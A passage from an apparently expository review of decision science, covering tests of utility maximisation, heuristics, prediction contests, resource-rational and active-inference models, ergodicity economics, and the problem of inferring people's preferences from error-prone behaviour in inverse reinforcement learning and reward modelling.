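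The experiment also cast doubt on a stable utility function. Half the participants read about gambles. The others read about jobs on the website where the researchers had recruited them, with the same amounts and chances of getting paid. Participants who had done few such jobs chose the riskier job about 60 per cent of the time, but the riskier gamble less than 30 per cent of the time. Perhaps they thought that good work would improve their chances of getting paid, in which case the job and the gamble weren't equivalent. Forsgren and colleagues suggest something similar.

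### A prediction contest

Each side in these disputes has mostly designed problems that its opponents' model gets wrong. In a study published in 2017, Ido Erev, Eyal Ert, Ori Plonsky and their colleagues instead invited other researchers to predict choices that nobody had yet seen.

They first reproduced 14 well-known departures from maximisation in a single setting, then collected choices in 60 randomly generated problems. People faced each problem 25 times and received feedback from the sixth choice onwards. Researchers could use these data to build their models before predicting how often people would choose each option in 60 new problems.

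The organisers supplied a baseline model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). In this model, a person estimates the average payout of each option and adds the average of a few outcomes she imagines. She may imagine them with their true probabilities, treat them all as equally likely, think only of the worst one, or notice only whether she would win or lose.

Suppose she can have \$3 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of \$4. The gamble's average payout is \$3.20. If she imagines a single outcome using the true odds, she will usually imagine winning \$4, which gives the gamble a total of 7.2 (3.2 + 4) against 6 (3 + 3) for the certain \$3. If she treats winning and losing as equally likely, she will imagine getting nothing half the time. When she does, the gamble's total is only 3.2, and she takes the \$3. The model predicts that she will sometimes choose each option.

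The twelve best of the 25 entries were all variants of BEAST. The winner's mean squared error was about 0.009, so its predictions typically missed the share of people choosing an option by nine or ten percentage points. Models that relied on machine learning alone did worse. In an earlier contest, published in 2010, the organisers included the priority heuristic as one of their baselines. Even after they added random errors to it, it predicted choices between described gambles less well than a version of prospect theory with random errors.

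BEAST's first step is to estimate expected value, so its success isn't evidence for models without values. But it also isn't a standard maximisation model. In BEAST, whether a person focuses on the worst outcome of one option can depend on what the other option offers, so she doesn't give each option a fixed score.

Success in a contest is also weak evidence of which calculations people perform. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* makes this point about choices between two options. Suppose one gamble offers a 40 per cent chance of \$30 and another a 20 per cent chance of \$50. The first has twice the chance of winning, while the second has a prize about 1.7 times as large. Someone who compares those two ratios, without working out what either gamble is worth, will take the first gamble. So will someone who calculates the gambles'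 expected values, which are \$12 and \$10. The two methods lead to the same choice for every pair of gambles that each have a single prize.

### Can we value one option at a time?

In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues used a much larger experiment to test whether people value options separately. They collected choices online for roughly ten thousand pairs of gambles and fitted neural networks to find the best formula within each class of theory, rather than comparing a few formulas from the literature. One network could learn any utility function for money but had to use the true probabilities. Another could also learn how people weight probabilities. A third could value each gamble in any way that didn't depend on the other gamble. The last could use every feature of both gambles to predict the choice.

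When each gamble has its own value $V$, models usually turn values into choices with a formula like

$$P(\text{choose A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V(A) - V(B))}}$$

This rules out many patterns even if $V$ can be any function. Suppose that people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time. Each difference in value is about 1, so the difference between A and C is about 2, and the model must predict that people choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. The predictions of a network that takes both gambles as input together don't have to follow this rule.

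With enough data, models that weighted probabilities predicted choices better than expected utility did. A network that valued each gamble separately, with no restriction on how, did better still, and the network that took both gambles as input did best. With less data the order was different, because the more flexible networks learned accidental patterns. Peterson and colleagues also found a simpler model that did nearly as well as the most flexible one. It blends two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and the blend depends on the pair of gambles. People therefore seemed to evaluate a gamble differently depending on the alternative.

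This doesn't necessarily mean that the values change. If people make more mistakes with complicated pairs, the probability of choosing A will depend on the pair even if each gamble has a fixed value. In 2024 Tobias Thomas and colleagues found signs of similar errors in the same data. When one gamble was better than the other in every respect, online participants' choices were closer to 50–50 than laboratory participants' were. Adding noise to a network trained on the laboratory data helped it predict the online choices. Some of what the networks learned may therefore reflect participants' inattention rather than how people value gambles.

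In 2025 Plonsky, Erev and colleagues combined the two approaches by giving BEAST's predictions, and the psychological ideas behind it, to a machine-learning program that could correct BEAST's mistakes. This hybrid predicted choices better than neural networks trained on large amounts of data and better than dozens of existing behavioural models. It also predicted choices well in experiments unlike those it had learned from.

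### How much is there left to explain?

A model's error is hard to interpret alone, because no model can predict choices perfectly when people with the same information choose differently. In 2022 Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed measuring a theory's completeness, which is the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

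Here $E_{\text{baseline}}$ is the error of a simple rule, $E_{\text{theory}}$ is the error of the theory, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error any rule could achieve with the same information. With a lot of data, researchers can estimate $E_{\text{best}}$ using machine learning or the average answer to each question.

For example, suppose people say how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of a lottery. If we predict that they will name the lottery's average payout, our squared error might be 100. If a theory reduces the error to 43, and the best possible prediction would reduce it to 40, the theory's completeness is $57/60$, or 95 per cent. Fudenberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory was about this complete in an experiment of this kind. A better theory that used only the prizes and their probabilities could therefore have explained little more about those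 answers.

A theory can be complete just because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Liang and Wayne Gao therefore also measured restrictiveness, which is how badly a theory fits made-up data. They generated answers at random, subject only to basic rules such as that people prefer more money to less, and fitted the theory to them as closely as possible. Restrictiveness is the theory's average error on these answers divided by the simple rule's, so a theory that reduces the error from 100 to 25 scores 0.25. Scores range from 0, for a theory that can fit anything, to 1, for a theory that never improves on the simple rule. Prospect theory was quite flexible for a model with so few parameters, and could fit much of the made-up data well.

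The two measures help to explain why the priority heuristic impressed people at first. It had no adjustable parameters, so predicting 87 per cent of majority choices was more impressive than it would have been for a flexible model. A large neural network, by contrast, may be nearly complete while ruling out almost nothing. Models are more informative when they rule out a lot and still predict well. By this standard, a utility function that depends only on the prizes and their probabilities is still useful in many experiments, although the larger data sets show that it misses something.

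### Networks with one to four units

Researchers have also used neural networks to look for the strategies that people and animals use in learning tasks, where they choose repeatedly and see the outcome of each choice. In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar fitted very small networks to the choices of individual animals and humans in six such tasks. Each network had one to four units that carried information from one choice to the next. These networks often predicted choices better than standard models of reinforcement learning or Bayesian inference, and about as well as much larger networks.

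Because the networks are so small, researchers can plot everything they do. A network with one unit carries a single number from trial to trial, and researchers can see how a reward changes it. In a task with two levers, that number can represent how strongly the animal favours one lever, but not a separate value for each. The simplest value learner has a constant learning rate, but the fitted networks often used learning rates that depended on what the animal currently preferred. If a one-unit network predicts choices as well as a larger one, the choices give no reason to think that the animal stores two values. It might still store them, since it could act only on the difference.

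The same year, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues at Google DeepMind used another method to produce a readable model. They had a language model write short computer programs to predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies, keep those that predicted well, and revise them. The best programs predicted choices better than leading models that scientists had designed by hand. A scientist can read such a program to see whether it keeps a value for each option, though two quite different programs may predict equally well.

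Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in 2025, is at the other extreme. They further trained a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data more accurately than specialised cognitive models did. It still predicted choices better than those models when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

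Critics doubted that this made Centaur a model of how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues showed that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with misleading ones. Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions surprisingly well, so it may have relied on patterns in the answers instead of understanding the task. Others found that when Centaur produced a whole series of choices itself, instead of just predicting a person's next one, its behaviour diverged from people's.

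However, a model can be a poor theory and still help researchers find a better one. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to study an experiment in which people chose between two products after reading several experts' ratings. A simpler model assumed that people chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well but the simpler model did not. These choices suggested that people were weighing both considerations together, and when the researchers revised the simpler model to do the same, it fitted about as well as Centaur. Adding the two considerations together gives each product a single score, so the revised model uses something like a value, which the original heuristics did not.

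### Who picks the heuristic?

If people use different heuristics for different problems, a test of any one heuristic could fail even if nobody was computing values. Sripada concedes that heuristics bypass the options' values, but argues that people use value to select the heuristic.

The argument relies on research by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths on how people learn which strategy to use. In their model, a person learns to predict how well each strategy will do on a given kind of problem, considering both the quality of the choices and the time they take. Suppose careful calculation would win her 30 cents more than a quick rule but take 17 seconds longer, and she values her time at a cent a second. She should calculate, because she gains 13 cents overall. If all the prizes were a tenth as large, calculating would win her only 3 cents more, so she should use the quick rule.

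Sripada cites two kinds of evidence. People tend to use heuristics that rely on only a few features when those are enough to find the best option, and to weigh up more features when they aren't. This shows that people adapt, but they could also do so by associating certain kinds of problem with certain heuristics. Lieder and Griffiths therefore tested their model against three simpler accounts of how people select strategies, including one based on associative learning. Their results from four learning situations favoured their model. Sripada thinks this evidence is important but not decisive.

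Even if he is right, people could select heuristics by value without putting apples and oranges on a common scale, just as they could when deciding whether to plan. They also might not store a value for each heuristic. A policy learner could treat heuristics as actions and become more likely to use whichever had worked better. To test this, an experimenter could train people on a high-earning pair of heuristics and a low-earning pair, as with the levers, and see whether they prefer the better heuristic from the low-earning pair to the worse one from the high-earning pair, as a policy learner should.

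## Would a different objective be better supported?

Another response to the evidence against maximisation is to keep the idea that people optimise but change what they optimise. Some researchers subtract a penalty for thinking from the value of the outcome. Someone who chooses a heuristic by weighing the quality of its choices against the time it takes is then still maximising something, but not just the value of what she ends up with. Others replace value with an agent's expectations about what it will observe, or with the rate at which wealth grows. These proposals differ a lot in how much a modeller can adjust after seeing the results.

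### Paying to think

An antelope that compared every possible escape route would be eaten before it found the best one. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use this example to introduce a model in which thinking has a price. The agent starts with a default policy $p_0$, which gives the probability of each option $x$ before it has thought about the choice. Thinking changes the policy to $p$, and the best $p$ maximises

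$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the agent keeps to its default and grows as the agent departs from that default. It represents the effort of thinking, and a larger $\beta$ gives this effort less weight.

To find the best policy, suppose the agent moves a little probability from option B to option A. For each unit it moves, it gains $U(A)-U(B)$ and pays an extra

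$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{p(A)}{p_0(A)} - \ln\frac{p(B)}{p_0(B)}\right]$$

At the best policy the gain equals the cost, or the agent could do better by moving more probability one way or the other. This is true of every pair of options, so

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}}$$

For example, a commuter might take the bus 90 per cent of the time and the train 10 per cent of the time if she doesn't think about it. Today the train is better by 2 units of utility. If $\beta$ is 1, she takes the train 45 per cent of the time, and if $\beta$ is 2, she takes it 86 per cent of the time. If $\beta$ is close to zero, she does almost no thinking and follows her default. If it is very large, she is an ordinary maximiser.

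Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from a few assumptions about the cost of narrowing down possibilities. They assume that the cost depends only on the probability of what remains, rises as that probability falls, and is the same whether the agent narrows the possibilities in one step or two. Narrowing eight equally likely routes to one must then cost three times as much as narrowing two to one. The work needed to squeeze a gas molecule into part of a box follows the same formula. But Ortega and Braun point out that a coin, a door and a train each need a different amount of work per unit of information. The argument therefore gives the form of the cost but not its size, and it doesn't show that a brain's costs take this form.

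The size usually has to be inferred from the choices themselves, which is difficult. Because $\beta$ and $U$ appear only as a product, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. The default causes a similar problem. A commuter who takes the train 45 per cent of the time might have a default of 45 per cent and not care how she travels, much as a hiker's prior can make up for her losses. An experimenter could try to measure the default by hurrying people until they have no time to think, then keep it fixed while varying what the options pay.

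Some researchers have directly controlled the penalties for time and error. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues asked people to estimate numbers and varied the two penalties separately. People usually stay too close to their first guess. As predicted, they moved further from it when the error penalty was higher and stayed closer to it when the time penalty was higher.

The logarithmic formula has done less well. In 2023 the economists Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh tested a closely related formula, in which the default is the person's own average behaviour. People were more attentive when accuracy earned them more, but their behaviour didn't match the formula in detail. The formula ignores how similar two situations look, for instance, so it implies that telling 49 red balls from 51 should be no harder than telling 30 from 70 if the stakes are the same. A more flexible formula fitted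 better. So there is better evidence that people economise on thinking than that they do so according to this particular formula.

Lieder and Griffiths described the general approach, which they call resource-rational analysis, in a 2020 review. A modeller specifies the task and the limits on the mind, works out the best method within those limits, and compares it with what people do. If people do something different, she may revise her assumptions about the task or the limits and start again. She then needs new data to test the revision, as with cost functions in models of movement.

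### Expecting what you want

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, replaces the value function with beliefs. The agent has a prior distribution over what it will observe, and it prefers observations that are probable under this prior. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability. An animal that "expects" to be fed finds hunger surprising, so it looks for food to make its expectation come true.

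The agent chooses the action $a$ with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln P(o \mid C)\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(P(s \mid o)\,\|\,P(s \mid a)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The first term is the surprise the agent should expect, where $o$ is what it will observe and $C$ stands for its preferences. If its prior gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food 0.1, the surprise is 0.11 for finding food and 2.30 for finding none. An action with an even chance of food therefore scores about 1.2.

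The second term rewards information, measured by how far an observation should shift the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world, $s$. Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent can look at a signpost first. The signpost is worth $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if it is always right, but only 0.13 if it is right three-quarters of the time. Under some further assumptions, the same total can be split into risk, which is the distance between the states the agent expects and those it prefers, and ambiguity, which is how unclear its observations will be.

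When the agent will see the outcome clearly, the information term equals the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how uncertain they are, so the agent should like variety for its own sake. Suppose it can have a chocolate bar for certain or an equal chance of each of four snacks, and the logarithm of its prior is 1 higher for the bar than the average for the four snacks. The lottery's entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which is more than 1, so the agent takes the lottery. An expected-utility maximiser with the same preferences would take the bar.

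*Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) tested this prediction on 20 hungry students in Salzburg. Each made 300 choices between lotteries over one to four snacks, knowing they would get a snack from one of the lotteries they chose. The researchers left out each student's most and least liked snacks, and in half the trials the lotteries had similar expected utilities. Using the students' own ratings as utilities, the researchers found that 16 of the 20 tended to favour variety, although three clearly avoided it.

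They then compared two models that differed only in whether they included entropy, and estimated each student's preferences from the choices. After a penalty for the number of parameters, the model with entropy did better for 15 students, but one student accounted for about two-thirds of its overall advantage. Both models also had a precision parameter, which controls how consistently someone follows her preferences. When the researchers gave everyone the same precision, the two models did about equally well. Precision multiplies the entropy term as well as the utilities, so fitting it separately for each student also lets the weight on variety differ between them.

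In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours, knowing that they would see a square in one of the colours they had picked. They also favoured the larger sets. This may be because people like to keep their options open, or because they are drawn to whichever side of the screen has more on it. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include a preference for entropy, but argue that active inference has the advantage of requiring one. If it does require one, the three students who avoided variety are evidence against the theory.

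### Is the prior a utility function?

We can turn any utility function $U$ over a finite set of outcomes into a prior by writing

$$P(o \mid C) = \frac{e^{U(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{U(o')}}$$

The logarithm of this prior is $U(o)$ minus a constant. Minimising the first term of $G$ is therefore the same as maximising expected utility, so critics who call the prior a renamed utility function are right about that term. The information term adds something to expected utility, as the snack lotteries show. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization*, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls surprise minimisation an extension of utility maximisation.

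Some supporters of active inference make the stronger claim that expected utility theory is a special case of it. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines one of their examples, in which an agent in a maze can gamble on an arm or first look at a cue that shows where the reward is. The right arm gives a gain of 1, and the wrong arm traps the agent with a loss of 1. The supporters had argued that an expected-utility agent would have no reason to look at the cue. Kuhn replies that the agent will look if it compares whole plans. Gambling is worth $0.5\times 1 - 0.5\times 1 = 0$ and looking first is worth 1, so the agent looks first even if it places no value on information for its own sake.

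Kuhn gives the example of a paraglider choosing between two mountains. She has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the top of the first, which is 1 km high, and a 40 per cent chance of reaching the top of the second, which is 1.5 km high. Otherwise she ends up in a chasm. The average height is 0.6 km either way, and the outcomes are equally uncertain, so she is indifferent if she is an active inference agent whose prior uses height in place of $U$ in the formula above. If she instead maximises expected utility, and her utility is the square root of height, the first mountain is worth 0.6 and the second about 0.49, so she chooses the first. Active inference can reproduce this choice if her prior also uses the square root, but then the modeller has given her a personal utility function. Kuhn thinks this fits badly with the theory's aim of explaining behaviour from physics instead of subjective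 tastes.

Kuhn also compares active inference with the model that penalises thinking. If the agent can see the state of the world, and its preferred states don't depend on which action it takes, the two models can lead to the same choices. If it can't see the state, their objectives differ by one term, because the agent penalised for thinking also has a reason to keep its observations varied. Since the models have so much in common, choices alone may often fail to show which theory is right.

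### Fifty per cent up, forty per cent down

The physicist Ole Peters proposed a different objective in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019). He argued that economists average over what might happen when they should average over what happens to one person through time. A quantity is ergodic if the two averages are equal.

In a talk, *Ergodicity Economics*, he introduced the idea with a coin toss that adds 50 per cent to a player's wealth if it lands heads. Tails removes 40 per cent. On average, a round multiplies her wealth by $(1.5+0.6)/2 = 1.05$, a gain of 5 per cent. But one head and one tail multiply it by $1.5\times 0.6 = 0.9$, so the typical growth per round is

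$$\sqrt{1.5\times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5.1 per cent. If she starts with \$100 and stakes everything for 100 rounds, the average result is about \$13,150. With 50 heads and 50 tails, though, she ends up with 52 cents, and she has only about a 14 per cent chance of finishing ahead. A few enormous fortunes account for the high average.

Someone who wants the fastest growth over time should therefore maximise the average change in the logarithm of her wealth, which means acting as if she had Bernoulli's utility function. If each toss instead adds or subtracts a fixed amount, she should maximise the average gain in money, which means acting as if her utility were linear. Peters's theory predicts that the same person will switch between these functions as her circumstances change.

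Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory makes no assumption about averages over time. It ranks gambles, including those that someone faces only once. They also argue that growth is sometimes a poor goal. Suppose a man has \$10,000 and three rounds to play. Process A divides his wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance each round of multiplying it by $10^{-200{,}000}$. The average change per round in the base-10 logarithm of his wealth is −3 under A and about −19 under B, so A has the higher growth rate. But A is certain to leave him with almost nothing, while B gives him a better than 99.9 per cent chance of \$10 million.

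Peters could answer that growth rates describe long runs, and that B would eventually ruin anyone. But Doctor and colleagues can construct a similar example for any fixed number of rounds by making the disaster rarer and worse. They add that people care about how much they can spend along the way, for example while raising children, as well as how fast their wealth grows.

### Adding and multiplying

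The theory still makes a prediction about choices, which Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* with 18 people in Copenhagen over two days. They gave each person 1,000 kroner (about \$155) at the start of each day. Participants then learned how each of nine abstract pictures changed their money. On one day the pictures added or subtracted fixed amounts, and on the other they multiplied the money by fixed factors. Participants next made 312 choices between pairs of pictures, with an even chance of getting either picture in the pair they chose. They didn't see the results, and at the end of the day the researchers applied ten of them to the participants' money.

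Meder and colleagues described people's caution with a number that is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. The theory predicted that this number would be 1 higher when the pictures multiplied than when they added, and on average it was 1.001 higher. In 25 of the choices, linear and logarithmic utility favoured different options. People chose the logarithmic option in 72 per cent of these choices when the pictures multiplied. They chose it 49 per cent of the time when the pictures added, although the theory predicted that they would then mostly choose the linear option.

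Doctor and colleagues had criticised an early version of this experiment. Multiplying is harder than adding, so people may have been more cautious because they were less sure what their choices would lead to. The analysis also ignored how people weight probabilities, which matters even for a coin toss. A person with linear utility who gives the better prize a weight of less than a half will prefer an even chance of \$60 or \$40 to an even chance of \$90 or \$10. A constant weight wouldn't easily explain why people became more cautious when the pictures multiplied their money, but it could distort the estimates for both days.

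*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) found a similar increase in caution only when people had to decide quickly. But *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Copenhagen experiment with 58 people and fixed several of its weaknesses. Participants could always see their wealth, and every choice changed it immediately. The measure of caution was about 0.10 when the pictures added to wealth and 1.06 when they multiplied it, and it was higher in the second case for all 58 participants. Peters was one of the researchers, but the team had registered its analysis in advance.

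These results count strongly against the idea that people apply one fixed utility function to their current wealth in every round. They are weaker evidence against a fixed utility function for final winnings, which Doctor and colleagues had said was the right thing to test. Suppose a woman has logarithmic utility for her final winnings, and she has 1,000 points and expects to win another 9,000 before the game ends. A coin toss to win or lose 400 points will leave her with a final total of 10,400 or 9,600, which is only as bad as losing 8 points for certain. If she considered only her current 1,000 points, the toss would be as bad as losing 83. So when the pictures add or subtract points, she will seem almost indifferent to risk. When they multiply her points, a toss that changes her current points by 40 per cent also changes her final total by 40 per cent, whenever it happens, so she will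 be as cautious as if she had logarithmic utility for her current points.

She would behave much as Peters predicts without changing her utility function. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by looking at the last few choices of the session in which the pictures add. With little left to win, she should become more cautious relative to her current wealth, while someone who maximises growth should not. Skjold and colleagues found the same shift in both halves of the session, but people usually had many choices left even in the second half.

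### Explaining one refusal

Suppose a man refuses Peters's coin toss. A modeller who includes a penalty for thinking can say that refusing is his default, that he finds the gamble hard to think about, or that his utility is concave. A modeller who uses active inference can say that he expects his wealth to stay roughly where it is. If he also refuses a series of tosses that each win him \$50 or lose him \$40, neither modeller has to change much. Peters's theory predicts that he will refuse the original toss if he has to keep staking everything, but accept the series if he can afford the losses, so the theory is wrong about him if he refuses both under those conditions.

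The growth theory is therefore the easiest of the three to refute, at least when the experimenter controls how wealth changes. But most experiments on risk offer people a single gamble, and Skjold and colleagues note that it is then unclear which function the theory predicts. A modeller who could decide afterwards whether someone was thinking of adding or multiplying would have much more freedom to fit the data. The theory also predicts the same function for everyone, yet participants who were more cautious when the pictures changed wealth by addition also tended to be more cautious when they changed it by multiplication (a correlation of 0.44).

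Active inference leaves the modeller the most freedom, since she chooses the prior, the possible states of the world and how they produce observations. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call the principle behind active inference almost tautological, and say that as mathematics it can't be falsified. They think a modeller has a falsifiable theory only once she commits to a specific model of how the agent's observations arise. For example, she could use the students' snack ratings to fix the prior before looking at any choices.

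## What should be assumed about error when inferring what someone wants?

A model that only has to predict choices can be wrong about what people want and still be useful. But economists who ask whether a tax leaves people better off, and engineers who want a machine to help its user, have to use people's behaviour to work out what they want. Since people make mistakes, both have to assume something about how people err, and different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same behaviour.

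Suppose a woman takes cake instead of salad at 8 lunches out of 10. If she usually takes what she wants and sometimes slips at random, she prefers cake. But perhaps she takes the cake automatically three times in four, because it is next to the till, and chooses salad 80 per cent of the time when she stops to think. She then takes cake with probability

$$0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.8$$

although she prefers salad. Watching more lunches would tell us more precisely how often she takes cake, but not which one she wants.

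An experimenter could make her wait a minute before choosing. If she has been taking cake out of habit, she should now usually take salad, but if she likes cake and sometimes slips, she should take cake at least as often as before. The result would be good evidence about how she chooses, but it couldn't rule out the objection that a minute's wait gives guilt time to override her real tastes.

### Noisy choice

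Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards behind a given policy, reversing the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding a good policy for given rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for this in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that behave well. They also thought that rewards often describe behaviour much more briefly than a policy does. Rewards can also be useful in new situations. If we know that a driver wants to reach the station quickly and safely, we can plan a route for her on roads she has never used.

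The simplest error model is that people make no errors. A perfect maximiser who takes both cake and salad must like them equally, so under this model a single slip changes the conclusion. Researchers therefore often assume Boltzmann choice, named after a formula from the physics of gases:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks better actions. For the woman at lunch, $\beta$ times the difference in value between cake and salad must be $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

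This model is attractive because it makes large mistakes rarer than small ones, adds only one parameter, and gives every action some probability, so no single choice can contradict it. It also lets us infer how strong a preference is. A perfect maximiser would take cake every time whether she liked it slightly more or much more than salad, but a Boltzmann chooser who takes it 8 times in 10 likes it more, relative to salad, than one who takes it 6 times in 10. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues which found that irrationality can make rewards easier to infer, provided the error model is right.

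In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) say the assumption that people are approximately optimal is false in fundamental ways. They think researchers have kept it partly because it leads to algorithms that work on large problems and make predictions about new situations.

Developers of language models use the same formula. People compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to score answers so that higher-scoring ones are more likely to win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that the noise in this method comes from economists' standard random utility model. Developers usually pool many people's comparisons, which adds an assumption about whose preferences count. Suppose three people each choose answer A over answer B 60 per cent of the time, and two others each choose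 B 95 per cent of the time. Most of them prefer A, but A wins only 38 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so the program gives B the higher score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such a score can act as a hidden social welfare function (a rule for combining people's interests).

### One lunch, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether we could infer people's wants and their mistakes together, without assuming a model of their errors. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all her biases. Any planner and reward function that together produce her behaviour count as an explanation of it.

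Imagine a second woman who always takes cake when she is tired and salad when she is rested. Here are five explanations:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Salad | Takes what she wants when rested and the opposite when tired |
| Nothing in particular | Would follow the same routine whatever she wanted |
| Cake when tired, salad when rested | Always takes what she wants |
| Salad when tired, cake when rested | Always takes the opposite of what she wants |
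| Cake | Takes what she wants when tired and the opposite when rested |

Many people would find the top row the most sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann call explanations like the next three degenerate. We can construct them for any behaviour, and the one in which she always takes what she wants uses the trivial utility function that rewards whatever she does. The bottom row gives her the opposite wants to the top row, and a planner that pursues the opposite of any wants it receives, so her behaviour is the same. This reversed explanation could make sense here, since she might love cake but feel too guilty to eat it when she has the energy to resist.

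All five explanations predict the same lunches, so observing her in more situations wouldn't help. A program like Centaur wouldn't solve the problem even if it predicted her perfectly, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume perfect knowledge of her behaviour. The choice of explanation doesn't matter for predicting what she does, but it matters for helping her. A helper who accepts the top row might hide the cake, and one who accepts the bottom row might hide the salad. Without an assumption about her planner, the helper can't do much to limit the possible damage either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, its loss under some possible wants is at least half of the largest loss possible.

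### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Informally, their argument runs as follows:

1. Any explanation lets us work out the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. A program for the behaviour therefore needs to be barely longer than a program for the simplest explanation.
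2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few more lines are enough to build each degenerate explanation. For example, we can pair the trivial utility function with a planner that picks the highest reward.
3. The degenerate explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing the signs of any explanation also takes only a few lines, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

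They also argue that a sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, though they don't prove it. It would have to specify every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why it seems to matter more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's problem in 1974, their subjects gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. But even if the sensible explanation were very short, simplicity wouldn't single it out, because the reversed explanation would be about as short.

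The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long and every other explanation takes a million, but they would already have to know which explanation was sensible. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can carry out basic steps such as reversing a sign. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, although "reasonable" has no accepted definition.

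Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we consider only how simple the reward is, we choose the explanation in which the woman wants nothing. If we consider only how simple the planner is, we may conclude that she always takes what she wants. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations either.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that we can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

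### Building in particular mistakes

One approach is to specify in advance the kinds of mistakes people might make. In the mid-2010s, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman wrote programs that inferred preferences and biases together, using a short list of possible biases such as false beliefs and a tendency to give in to immediate temptation. In one example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A program that allows only for random errors infers that he prefers doughnuts, but one that allows for temptation can infer that he prefers the café, especially if at other times he takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop.

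This excludes the stranger explanations, but the program can find only biases that somebody has put on the list. Some biases also have little effect on behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers who planned as if some objects on the road didn't exist. In their model, a driver pays attention to an object if this improves her route enough to be worth the effort, but she may also have a bias towards noticing or ignoring objects of that kind. The researchers could estimate a bias against noticing traffic cones quite well from the drivers' routes. A bias against noticing parked cars was harder to estimate, because the penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times the penalty for hitting a cone, so it was usually worth noticing parked cars despite the bias.

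In this experiment the researchers knew what the drivers wanted and inferred only their biases. If they had known neither, they could have concluded either that a driver who crossed a patch of ice had overlooked it or that the driver did not mind the risk of skidding.

### Learning the mistakes

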